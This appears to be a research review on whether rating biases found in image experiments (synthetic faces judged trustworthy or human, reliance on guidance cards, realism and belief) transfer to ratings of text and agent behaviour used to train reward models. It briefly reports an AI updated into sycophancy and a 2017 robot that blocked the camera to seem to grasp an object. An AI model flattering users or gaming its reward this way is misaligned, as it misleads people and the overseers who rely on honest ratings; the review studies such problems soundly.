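# Whether rater-bias findings from image ratings transfer to text and agent behaviour ratings

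## What the question is and how a rating bias is measured

In AI evaluation, a rating bias is the effect that something other than quality has on the score people give an output. For example, a long answer may score higher than a short one that is equally correct. Length is a surface feature, a property that raters notice but that does not make the output correct. A photograph may also score lower because its caption says an AI system made it. Much of the careful experimental work on such effects used pictures, especially faces, but much of the rating that AI developers depend on is of written answers or records of what an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) did on a job. The question is how far the findings from pictures apply to ratings of text and agent behaviour.

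### Where the ratings go

Developers collect ratings to compare systems and to train them. For comparing systems on open-ended tasks, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) described a single overall score from human readers as the de facto standard. For training, the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out in three stages in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated pairs of prompts and responses. Raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

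The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal and close to one when A's score is much higher. Training adjusts r to make the formula match the raters' choices as closely as possible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a choice records which response the rater preferred but not why. If raters favour long answers, r will tend to rise with length.

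Collecting more ratings averages out independent errors around a stable preference, but it does not remove a bias that pushes many judgments in the same direction. This applies to any shared bias, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the argument about raters worn down by distressing working conditions, a hypothesis for which they offer an audit plan but no measurements.

The final training stage can then amplify the raters' bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF dramatically amplified a length preference that was only slight in the rating data. But bias does not always come from the raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of surface features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with human choices, so the models favoured features that people, on average, slightly disfavoured.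 A bias found in raters is a good reason to inspect the reward model, but the size of the bias in the model has to be measured separately.

In one public case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists among the changes an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal. Because OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, this case does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

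The problem appeared early in work on agents. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement using human choices between short segments of behaviour, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

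### Why the evidence comes from pictures

To measure a bias, an experimenter needs to know how good each output really is, and for written answers that knowledge is hard to get. Hosking and colleagues had several people mark the same answers for errors. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused the request and 0.64 on whether the answer contained a factual error, which takes far more effort to check.

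An experimenter who shows people faces knows in advance which are real and which are synthetic. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) chose a real-or-synthetic face task for reasons like this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Sophie Nightingale, a member of the team, had already validated the pictures with a colleague in a study published in 2022. Because earlier participants' accuracy was on record, the team could select 80 faces that were difficult but that most people could classify, with past accuracy between 64% and 84%. Every participant judged all 80.

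Portraits are convenient to study, but a portrait contains no claims that could be true or false, and researchers often ask different questions about portraits than the one a rater of written answers faces.

### Four judgments

An authenticity judgment is a decision about whether a photograph is real, and it has a correct answer. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy the person in the photograph seems to the rater. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often a person's answer follows advice from another source, whether or not the source is right. A preference is a choice of the better of two outputs, and most reward models learn from preferences.

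The literature often does not distinguish between recognising AI-made content, liking it, trusting an adviser and following the advice, but a finding about one is not evidence about the others. For example, a person can recognise an image as AI-made and still prefer it to the photograph beside it, or call an adviser trustworthy and still ignore the advice.

The face experiment by Pearson and colleagues shows how easily the measures can give different results. Each face came with a card that predicted "real" or "synthetic". The researchers had made up the predictions, attributed them to an AI for some participants and to humans for others, and made half of them wrong. On average, participants' answers matched the card for 47.6 of the 80 faces. That count overstates their reliance on the cards, because with half the cards wrong, a participant who ignored them all would still match about 40.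 The cards therefore account for a net eight answers or so. Participants who said they had always used the guidance matched only 49.7, so self-reported reliance is a poor substitute for counting matches.

Accuracy alone would not have shown the effect. It was 66% with cards and 67% in the earlier study without them, because the right cards raised accuracy about as much as the wrong ones lowered it.

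### A rating as a sum

A simple model makes the idea of a bias exact:

rating = a × quality + b × surface feature + rater effect + item effect

The rater effect accounts for people who rate everything generously or strictly, and the item effect accounts for whatever else makes one output more appealing than another. The coefficient a is how much a rating rises when quality rises by one unit. The coefficient b, the rating bias, is how much the rating rises when the surface feature increases by one unit and quality stays the same. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, similarly defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of their quality.

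The hard part of measuring a rating bias is keeping quality the same. Changing only the label on an output leaves its quality unchanged, but changing an answer's tone may not. When Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to respond hesitantly, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, so the hesitant answers differed in more than tone. The researchers had to check a sample of outputs themselves before they could conclude that a confident tone leads raters to overlook errors. Raters' own error reports can't replace a separate measure of quality, because raters in the same study marked an answer as less factual when it appeared under the wrong question, although its facts had not changed.

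The size of b depends on the rating scale, so it can't be used to compare media. The ratio b/a avoids this problem because it measures how much quality would change the rating as much as one unit of the surface feature does. Suppose raters score labelled diagrams of an engine from 0 to 100 and written explanations of the same engine from 1 to 7. Each diagram and explanation contains ten checkable claims and comes in a plain and a polished version. The numbers in the table are invented.

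| Invented example | Diagrams | Written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| a: points for one more correct claim | 8 | 0.15 |
| b: points for polish | 8 | 0.3 |
| b as a share of the scale's range | 8% | 5% |
| b/a: correct claims that polish is worth | 1 | 2 |

Polish makes up for two missing claims in a written explanation but only one in a diagram, so the bias is twice as strong in text, even though polish seems to matter more for diagrams in raw points and as a share of the scale. If raters use a wider or narrower range of the scale, a and b change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. The ratio still depends on the units of quality and polish, so an experimenter has to make "one correct claim" and "polished" mean much the same in both media, for instance by testing beforehand that people notice the difference in polish equally often.

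The ratio also carries over to comparisons. When one rater compares two outputs, that rater's general strictness cancels out, and the choice depends, ignoring item effects, on a × (difference in quality) + b × (difference in surface feature). Fitting this model to choices gives a and b as preference coefficients, the weights that predict which output wins. With the invented figures for text, a polished explanation would win half of its comparisons against a plain one with two more correct claims. A reward model that reproduced those choices would give the two the same score. In the last stage of training, the language model could then gain as much from polish as from two more correct claims, and polish may well be easier to produce.

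A large b/a can arise because raters strongly favour polish or because they hardly notice errors. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. When a is that small, even a modest b produces a large ratio, and when a is close to zero the ratio is too unstable to use. The cause matters because a fact-checking tool would help raters who miss errors but do little for raters who see them and still prefer the polished answer. Studies should therefore report a and b alongside b/a.

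### What would count as transfer

If a bias appears in image ratings, the weakest claim about text is that the bias has the same direction there, meaning that raters favour the feature in both media, by whatever amount. A stronger claim is that b/a is also of similar size, and "transfer" without further qualification means both the same direction and a similar size. The most demanding claim is that the bias grows or shrinks in the same way in both media when raters have less time, more expertise or better means to check.

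The claim a reader needs depends on how they will use it. Knowing a bias's direction is enough to decide what to look for, but correcting a score for length or polish requires knowing its size. Applying a remedy from image ratings to other ratings requires the claim about conditions, because extra viewing time might halve a bias in ratings of photographs but not affect an equally large bias in ratings of agents' work.

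### Telling apart and leaning

Authenticity judgments need a different measure because each answer is either right or wrong. In another invented example, Anna and Ben each judge 100 real and 100 AI-made photographs. Anna answers "real" for 84 of the real photographs and 50 of the AI-made ones, while Ben does so for 67 and 33. Both are right 134 times out of 200, but Anna mistakes more of the AI-made photographs for real ones.

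Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from a leaning towards one answer. Here a hit is the answer "real" to a real photograph, and a false alarm is the answer "real" to an AI-made one. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Flowers in the Attic*, a study of people searching for faces and flowers in visual noise, gives the formulas:

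d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

Anna's d′ is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 and her c is −0.50, so she tells the photographs apart moderately well and leans towards "real". Ben's d′ is 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88 and his c is 0, so he leans neither way. A caption that made people answer "real" more often to both kinds of photograph would lower c and could leave d′ unchanged.

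A d′ of zero means that a person cannot tell the two kinds apart, and d′ can also be negative. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants recruited online averaged −0.49. They called real faces synthetic more often than they called synthetic faces synthetic, so they were responding to some visible difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

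Both numbers depend on what the researcher counts as a hit. Pearson and colleagues report a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, and they interpret the negative c as a leaning towards "real". But they defined a hit as a correct answer beside a correct card, and a false alarm as a wrong answer beside a wrong card. With only two possible answers, the participant agreed with the card in both cases. Their averages fit this reading. Agreement with 30.3 of the 40 correct cards and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones gives a d′ of about 0.87 and a c of about −0.26, close to the published values. On these definitions, the negative c indicates that participants leaned towards the card, which is reliance. This would also explain why participants who said they had not used the guidance had a c that was 0.26 higher than those who said they always had. It remains unclear whether participants also leaned towards "real".

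### The average study and the next one

When researchers pool estimates of a bias from many experiments in a meta-analysis, they usually report the average effect with a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how precisely they know that average. Because this interval does not show how much the effect varies between studies, they also need a prediction interval, the range in which to expect the true effect in a new, comparable study.

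Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use the example of 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. The outcome is a quality-of-life questionnaire on which lower scores are better. The average change was −7.39 points, with a confidence interval from −10.30 to −4.47, so the programmes almost certainly help on average. The prediction interval ran from −19.95 to 5.18, so the true effect in the next comparable setting could be a large benefit, zero, or slight harm.

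The formula shows where the extra width comes from:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Adding studies shrinks SE but does not make the true effects more alike. In the exercise example, the published intervals imply an SE of about 1.5 points and a τ of about 6, so nearly all the width comes from real differences between trials.

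A prediction interval based on few studies is unreliable. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 3 to 100 studies. They stress that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many such intervals, so any single published interval may cover noticeably more or less.

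If face studies show an average bias far from zero but their prediction interval includes zero, the next face study may show no bias. The interval is a less reliable guide to a study of text, because its formula assumes that the new study resembles the pooled ones, and it is disputed whether text ratings resemble face ratings in this respect.

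## What experiments on images found about trust and realism

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid reported that people could not tell synthetic faces from photographs, and that they found the synthetic faces more trustworthy. Much of the later work on AI-made images repeats, explains or disputes one of these results. The two results concern different judgments, and studies of newer image generators have found one without the other.

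### Which faces people trust

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, used 400 photographs and 400 faces generated by a program called StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images that a second network misclassifies as photographs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 315 people who sorted 128 faces into real and synthetic were right about 48% of the time, and that another 219 people, who had learned beforehand what to look for, were right only 59% of the time.

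In the trust experiment, 223 people rated the trustworthiness of 128 faces, and the synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average than the real ones. The experiment measured perceived trustworthiness but not reliance, because participants did not have to take advice from the people pictured or lend them money.

*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, a follow-up by a team led by Alexis McGuire that included Nightingale and Farid, added faces from a diffusion model. Such a model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 participants judged whether 96 faces were real and were right 58.4% of the time. A new group then rated the trustworthiness of 96 faces from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70. GAN faces scored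 about 8% higher than real ones, close to the 7.7% difference found in 2022, and the diffusion faces' lead was twice as large.

Participants trusted the diffusion faces most but found them less realistic than the GAN faces. McGuire suggested that different psychological mechanisms may lie behind the two judgments. A test of whether image findings transfer to text will have to treat trust and realism separately.

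These experiments don't show which features of the synthetic faces raised trust. Changing the generator can change expression, lighting, age and background all at once. The diffusion faces came from Adobe Firefly, which was trained on stock photographs and openly licensed images, as Ivory and Nightingale (2026) point out in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*. If stock photographs mostly show smiling people in good light, that alone could explain some of the extra trust. The ratings also can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows how trustworthy the photographed people are and the synthetic people do not exist. The experiments therefore found a difference in impressions, which is only loosely a rating bias if that means an effect with quality held constant.

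### AI faces that look more human than photographs

Overall accuracy in the 2022 detection experiment was 48%, but it differed greatly between groups of faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed the data by race and then showed the white faces to 124 new participants, all white US residents. Each participant judged 50 AI faces and 50 real ones.

| Faces | AI faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
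|---|---|---|
| White, 2022 data | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Non-white, 2022 data | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White, new participants | 65.9% | 51.1% |

Miller and colleagues call the pattern for white faces hyperrealism. The measure is again an authenticity judgment. In the new experiment d′ averaged −0.49, so participants saw a difference but misread which faces were human. They also leaned towards answering "human" overall, and the group averages give a c of about −0.22 when "human" is treated as the answer of interest.

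Participants who misjudged more of the AI faces were also more confident about them (a correlation of 0.39). With real faces, participants who made more errors were less confident (−0.24). Rating projects sometimes give more weight to confident raters, which on AI faces like these would tend to favour those who made more errors.

To find out what had misled people, the researchers asked 610 others to rate the same faces without telling them that any were AI-made. Each person rated one of 14 attributes, such as how familiar or symmetrical the faces looked. The researchers then used a statistical model to link these ratings to how often the earlier participants had judged each face human. AI faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and the earlier participants took these qualities as signs that a face was human. They correctly treated attractiveness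 and symmetry as signs of AI, but these cues influenced them less. The combined effect of the misread cues was −0.67 in standardised units, against 0.37 for the correctly read cues.

A machine-learning classifier given only the 14 average ratings for each face sorted 94% of the faces correctly, so people had perceived the relevant differences but misinterpreted them. The same error could occur with text, since readers also have to decide whether regular, familiar-looking work points to a person or a machine.

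Hyperrealism may not be a general fact about AI images, because the faces tested were screened and only the white ones showed the effect. If researchers keep only the most convincing synthetic faces, these will naturally do well against photographs that nobody chose for realism. Miller and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that preselected especially realistic faces. Their own set went through a milder screening that removed faces with obvious rendering errors. They reply that people who use AI faces online screen them too, and that the same screening applied to every race, so it can't explain the difference between races. This doesn't establish how often an unscreened white AI face would pass as human, and that rate may well be lower than the 65.9%.

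The racial difference suggests that the effect depends on the generator's training data. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were white, so it had more examples from which to produce typical white faces. The new experiment also had only white participants, although in the 2022 data participants' own race made no significant difference to how they judged white faces. Because the bias appears for one group of faces but not for others from the same program, it seems unlikely to transfer at a fixed size. People also found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces, which is another reason for caution.

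People also have trouble identifying AI images other than strangers' faces, though how much varies. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) reported that viewers could not tell the two apart even when they knew the faces. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, a study of landscapes, architecture and interiors, found an accuracy of 63.7%, clearly above chance. Participants in that study mostly underestimated their performance, so the overconfidence that accompanied errors on AI faces is not a general feature of judging AI images.

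### Does averageness explain it?

The usual explanation for both results is that synthetic faces are unusually average. It comes from face-space theory, which holds that people represent each face as a point in a space with the average face at its centre. Faces near the centre resemble many others, so they seem familiar and are hard to remember. A generator that reproduces the most common features of its training images should produce faces near the centre. Many GANs also use the truncation trick, a setting that draws images only from the best-learned central part of the network's range. This improves picture quality but reduces variety.

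Miller and colleagues' data already gave reason to doubt the theory. Raters found AI faces less distinctive than real ones, as the theory predicts, but distinctiveness had almost no influence on whether people judged a face human once the model controlled for the other attributes. If averageness mattered, it did so through related attributes such as familiarity.

Ivory and Nightingale tested the explanation on 1,200 faces, 400 each from photographs, StyleGAN2 and Adobe Firefly, using the realism and trust ratings that McGuire's team had collected. They used software to locate 478 points on each face, aligned the faces for position, size and rotation, and measured how far each one was from the average real face of the same race and gender. Both kinds of synthetic face were closer to that average than the real faces were. But people's accuracy in judging whether faces were real or AI-generated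 did not change significantly as faces became more average in any of the 24 combinations of source, race and gender.

The link with trust was less consistent. More average faces looked more trustworthy in 10 of the 24 combinations and less trustworthy in one, photographs of East Asian men. The relation was strongest for GAN faces of white women, where each standard deviation increase in averageness was associated with 0.66 points more trust on the seven-point scale. At the usual 5% threshold, 24 tests would produce about one false positive on average, so ten results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

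Averageness could explain a little under half of the extra trust in GAN faces, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. GAN faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real ones, and each standard deviation of averageness went with about 0.29 points more trust (the mean across the eight race and gender groups of GAN faces). That gives about 0.15 points of the GAN faces' 0.33-point lead. For diffusion faces, the same calculation gives less than 0.1 points of a 0.67-point lead. Diffusion faces were no more average than GAN faces, yet people trusted them more, so averageness can't explain that difference.

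Ivory and Nightingale measured the geometry of faces, but a face can be geometrically typical without looking typical. The theory may therefore still hold for perceived averageness, but it is too weak at present to support a prediction about text, such as that readers will trust prose more because it is typical.

### Realistic pictures and false headlines

People who rate written answers usually have to decide whether a claim is true, which participants in face experiments do not have to do. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) studied a task closer to this in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They showed 212 people in the United States 40 headlines with pictures. The 20 true headlines had real news photographs. The 20 false ones had AI images from a web forum, and the researchers wrote the headlines to match the images. Participants first rated how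 realistic and surprising each picture was and how strongly it supported its headline, then rated in a second round how much they believed the headline, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

For false headlines, each additional point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each additional point of evidence strength with 0.29. Surprisingness made no difference. A picture rated 8 for realism would therefore be associated with about 1.8 points more belief than one rated 3, if the two were equal in the other respects. That is a sizeable difference, given that average belief in the false headlines was 4.14.

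This experiment is especially relevant to text because believing a headline is close to judging an answer factually correct. Belief is distinct from perceived trustworthiness, reliance and preference, and also from judging authenticity, since a person can believe a story while suspecting the picture. The experiment does not show that realism caused the belief, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who finds a story plausible may therefore see its picture as more realistic. A stronger test would randomly pair the same false headline with a more or less realistic version of the same picture.

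Two further findings suggest that realism's influence depends on what else people attend to. After participants read that a headline was false, their average belief fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and neither realism nor evidence strength predicted their remaining belief. A separate group of 150 people, who rated belief without first rating the pictures, believed the false headlines slightly more, at 4.41, while belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups. Looking closely at the pictures may therefore have made people slightly less likely to believe false headlines. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the two groups took part in separate experiments.

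### Realism and following a detector

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, manipulated realism instead of relying on each participant's own ratings. They used ratings from 75 other people to choose 40 images of the kind that circulates as disinformation, half of them AI-made. They then randomly assigned 292 people in the United Kingdom to see either ten realistic-looking images or ten unrealistic-looking ones. The images also differed in emotional tone, which had no detectable effect.

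Participants first judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They called 67% of the less realistic AI images AI-generated, but only 54% of the more realistic ones, and they were less confident about the more realistic ones. They then saw a commercial detection tool's verdict and could change their answer, which counted as relying on the tool. They changed their answers 41% of the time for more realistic images and 34% of the time for less realistic ones. After adjustment for confidence and other factors, the odds of changing an answer were 1.46 times as high for more realistic images. Each additional point of confidence on a seven-point scale lowered the odds by about 18%.

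People changed their answers more often for realistic AI images, but this may be partly or wholly because their first answers to those images were more often wrong. A person whose first answer already matched the tool's verdict had no reason to change it, and the analysis covered all 2,920 answers, including those that the tool confirmed. To test whether realism makes people more willing to defer to a machine, one would count changes only among the answers that the tool contradicted.

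The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because each participant saw images from only one realism condition, so ten answers from one person are not ten independent tests of realism. As Farooq and de Vreese describe them, the regressions used single answers as the unit of analysis, which probably makes the result look more precise than it is. The tool's verdict was also always correct, so the experiment could not distinguish sensible use of a good tool from excessive trust in it.

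### What the wrong cards did

Excessive trust can be detected only when some of the guidance is wrong. Pearson and colleagues ran an experiment with 80 faces and made-up guidance cards, half of which were wrong. Each face appeared with a correct card for some participants and a wrong card for others, so the difficulty of the face could not determine which kind of card it got. The experiment measured both authenticity judgments and reliance on the guidance.

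The 295 participants agreed with the correct cards more often than with the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more often when it was useful. This doesn't follow, because a participant who never looked at the cards would also agree with the correct ones more often, by being right about most faces. The earlier participants who had no cards judged 67% of faces correctly, which gives a baseline.

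| | Correct cards | Wrong cards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected from people who ignore the cards | 26.8 of 40 (67%) | 13.2 of 40 (33%) |
| Agreement observed | 30.3 of 40 (75.75%) | 17.3 of 40 (43.25%) |
| Difference | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The cards raised agreement by about the same amount whether they were right or wrong. The two increases are even closer when measured in z values, as in signal detection theory. The observed proportion was 0.7575 with correct cards (z = 0.70, up from a baseline of 0.44) and 0.4325 with wrong cards (z = −0.17, up from −0.44), so z rose by 0.26 and 0.27 respectively.

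These shifts match the c of about −0.26 calculated earlier, which measures the pull towards the cards. The d′ of 0.87 is nearly the same as the 0.88 that people without cards would have at 67% accuracy. So participants told the faces apart about as well as they would have without the cards, but they also leaned towards the answer on the card.

The baseline is open to dispute because the paper also lists past accuracy for the selected faces, which averages about 71%. With that figure, the correct cards would have added only about 2 agreements and the wrong ones nearly 6, which would make strategic use even less plausible. Participants' own accounts point in a similar direction. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with 20.1 wrong cards, compared with only 14.0 for those who said they had not used it, while both groups agreed with 29.6 correct cards. However, people who are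 worse at the task may be more likely to rely on guidance, so this comparison can't show how much harm the cards did.

People who said they trusted others more had a slightly lower c, which Pearson and colleagues interpret as a tendency to see faces as real. But if c measures agreement with the cards under the paper's definitions, the result means that these people followed the cards slightly more often.

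The stated source of the guidance made no significant difference. Participants agreed with 48.4 of 80 cards when the cards were attributed to an AI and 46.9 when they were attributed to humans. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for this difference of 1.5 is about −0.4 to 3.4. A very large preference for AI advice is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible, since the cards' net effect was only about eight answers.

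Pearson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, because participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart, and this relation was significant among those with AI cards but not among those with human cards. But a relation that is significant in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The comparison of AI and human guidance is more direct evidence, and it found no clear difference.

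### Doubting everything

The errors so far mostly involve believing too readily. Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023), in *GenAI Mirage*, proposed an opposite error called the impostor bias, which is a systematic tendency to question whether images, audio and video are authentic, often by assuming that AI made them. Their main concern was forensic work, where the bias could lead an examiner to dismiss genuine evidence.

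In a later study in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, Casu, Guarnera, Zangara and two colleagues tested 746 people on five versions of an image questionnaire. They measured authenticity judgments and changes of opinion after an algorithm's suggestion. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%, around chance. The researchers report consistently higher doubt about AI-generated images, which they say validates the impostor bias.

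People who doubt AI images more than photographs are to some extent telling the two apart, so that pattern does not show a general bias towards doubt. The impostor bias, as originally defined, should appear as excessive doubt about genuine photographs, or in signal detection terms as a bias towards answering "AI" for both kinds of image. The white participants in Miller and colleagues' study were instead biased towards answering "human", though they judged only faces and the bias could differ with other material.

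Participants also changed their opinions after algorithmic suggestions, which Casu and colleagues take as confirmation of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment. The changes show that participants relied on the suggestions, but testing whether people yield more to a machine than to another person requires a comparison with human guidance, like the one Pearson and colleagues made. Men changed their opinions more than women in all five versions of Casu and colleagues' questionnaire, whereas Pearson and colleagues found no demographic differences in the use of guidance.

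In one of the five versions, accuracy fell by about 1.7% with each successive image, which Casu and colleagues attribute to fatigue. The other four showed no such decline, so it may have been related to the particular images or their order.

### Findings to look for in text and agent ratings

None of these experiments asked people which of two outputs was better, so they provide no direct evidence about the preference judgments that most reward models learn from. They did find separate effects, each with a counterpart that an experimenter could look for in written answers or in records of an agent's work.

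| Finding with images | Judgment | Question for text and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces look more trustworthy than real ones | Perceived trustworthiness | Does AI-written prose make its supposed author seem more trustworthy? |
| People take familiar, regular features as signs of a human | Authenticity | Do readers take typical, well-formed prose as human? |
| People who misjudge more AI faces are more confident about them | Authenticity, with confidence | Are the raters who miss most errors the surest of their scores? |
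| False headlines are more believable with pictures that people find realistic | Belief in a claim | Do screenshots or citations make a false report of finished work more believable? |
| People change their answers more often after a detector's verdict when images look realistic | Reliance | Do raters defer more to an automated score when an answer looks good but is hard to judge? |
| Wrong guidance pulls people about as strongly as correct guidance | Reliance | Does a faulty test result sway a reviewer as much as a sound one? |
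| People may doubt genuine images because AI could have made them (proposed, not established) | Authenticity | Do readers doubt human writing for the same reason? |

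## Images and text compared directly: detection, credibility and AI labels

The most direct way to test whether a bias carries over from images to text is to run the same experiment on both. Few researchers have done this, but some have presented the same speeches as text, audio and video, and others have put AI-authorship labels (statements, true or false, that AI made an item) on paintings, faces, news summaries and literary prose. These experiments cover authenticity judgments, belief and preference, and whether a bias carries over depends on which of the three is measured.

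### Spotting fabricated speeches

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people. Most of the experiments used 32 short speeches presented as Donald Trump's or Joe Biden's, half of them real and half fabricated. To make the fabricated ones, the researchers wrote a script, recorded a voice actor reading it, and used software to match the president's lips in an existing video to the new words. Participants received each speech in one of several forms, such as a transcript, audio or video, and judged whether it was fabricated.

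In the first experiment, participants knew that half the speeches were fabricated and learned the answer after each one. In the third, they had neither advantage, and a program, rather than actors, imitated the presidents' voices.

| Form of the speech | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64–69%, depending on subtitles | 62% |
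| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with audio | 85–86% | 74% |

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. An earlier experiment they cite, which used only 15 videos, found no difference between text, audio and video.

People wrote the fabricated transcripts, and participants judged whether a president had said the words, so these figures don't show that people are worse at judging AI-written text than AI-made images. The researchers also balanced the set between speeches that fitted the president's known views and speeches that clashed with them. This made that fit, the obvious clue in a transcript, much less useful, so the 57% accuracy is partly a result of the design.

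The advantage of sound also depends on the technology, so a gap between media measured with one generation of software is a poor guide to the gap with the next. In the second experiment, people recognised 83% of the fabricated videos with an actor's voice but 72% of those with a synthetic one. Accuracy on audio alone fell from 81% to 65% between the first and third experiments, probably for the same reason, although the missing feedback may have contributed. Accuracy on transcripts, which contain no voice, hardly changed.

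People who rate written answers are seldom asked whether the text is authentic. The fifth experiment is closer to their situation, because its 200 participants were only asked to write down what came to mind. They voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fabricated videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. For audio the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%, and for transcripts 7.3% and 4.8%. If a voiced suspicion of a fabricated speech counts as a hit, d′ is about 1.10 for video, 0.24 for audio and 0.21 for transcripts. The figure for transcripts may be too low, because the three of the researchers who decided which comments expressed suspicion agreed less often about transcripts than about videos.

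### A realistic picture beside a false voice

In the fourth experiment, participants judged whether a voice belonged to the president or to an actor. Some heard only the sound, while others also saw genuine footage of the speech. Both groups were about 80% accurate, but their errors leaned in opposite directions. Those who heard only the sound attributed 55% of the voices to an actor, compared with 45% for those who also saw the footage.

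If a hit is a real voice judged "real", the published accuracies give a d′ of about 1.72 for sound alone and 1.68 with footage, while c falls from 0.17 to −0.17. The footage barely changed people's ability to tell real voices from fake ones, but it made them more willing to accept any voice as real. This is a clean example of a surface feature in one medium biasing a judgment about another. Because the researchers assigned the footage, it is also better causal evidence than the link Guo, Zhong and Hu found between realistic pictures and belief in false headlines.

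### Detection close to chance

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people on images, audio and video in an imitation social media feed. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Adding sound to the same 30 clips raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%. Sound raised accuracy much more in the experiments on political speeches, perhaps because many people know how Trump and Biden sound.

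Overall accuracy was near 50%, but participants were right about 64.6% of authentic items and only 38.8% of items with synthetic content. With "authentic" as the target response, this gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about −0.33, meaning that participants could hardly tell the two kinds apart and usually chose "authentic". Overall accuracy hides this bias, so a comparison of media has to report c as well.

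Cooke and colleagues did not include text. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a survey of 3,002 people in three countries that covered text, images and audio, in which most participants were guessing whether work was AI-generated. The difficulty of recognising AI work therefore carries over from images to text. This is a weak form of transfer, because it shows only that the generators are good in both media.

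### Writing that seems more human than human writing

Hyperrealism, the tendency to judge some AI faces human more often than real ones, has a counterpart in text. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Porter and Machery in which readers judged AI-written poems to be human more often than poems by famous poets. The AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, now an old and fairly weak model. In one of these experiments the human poets included Chaucer, Shakespeare and Eliot, who are hard to read, and plainer human poems might have been judged human more often.

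Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found a similar error with self-descriptions like those in online profiles. Readers treated first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. These signs were misleading, and readers relied on them so predictably that a language model could be used to produce text that seemed more human than text written by people.

In both images and text, people associate certain features with humans, and AI output can have more of those features than real faces or human writing do. But a well-proportioned face and a mention of one's family have nothing in common except that association, so a researcher could not have predicted the cues in text from those in faces. The effect also arose in different ways. The white AI faces passed as human after only light screening, whereas Jakesch and colleagues' strongest result came from text made to fit readers'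 expectations.

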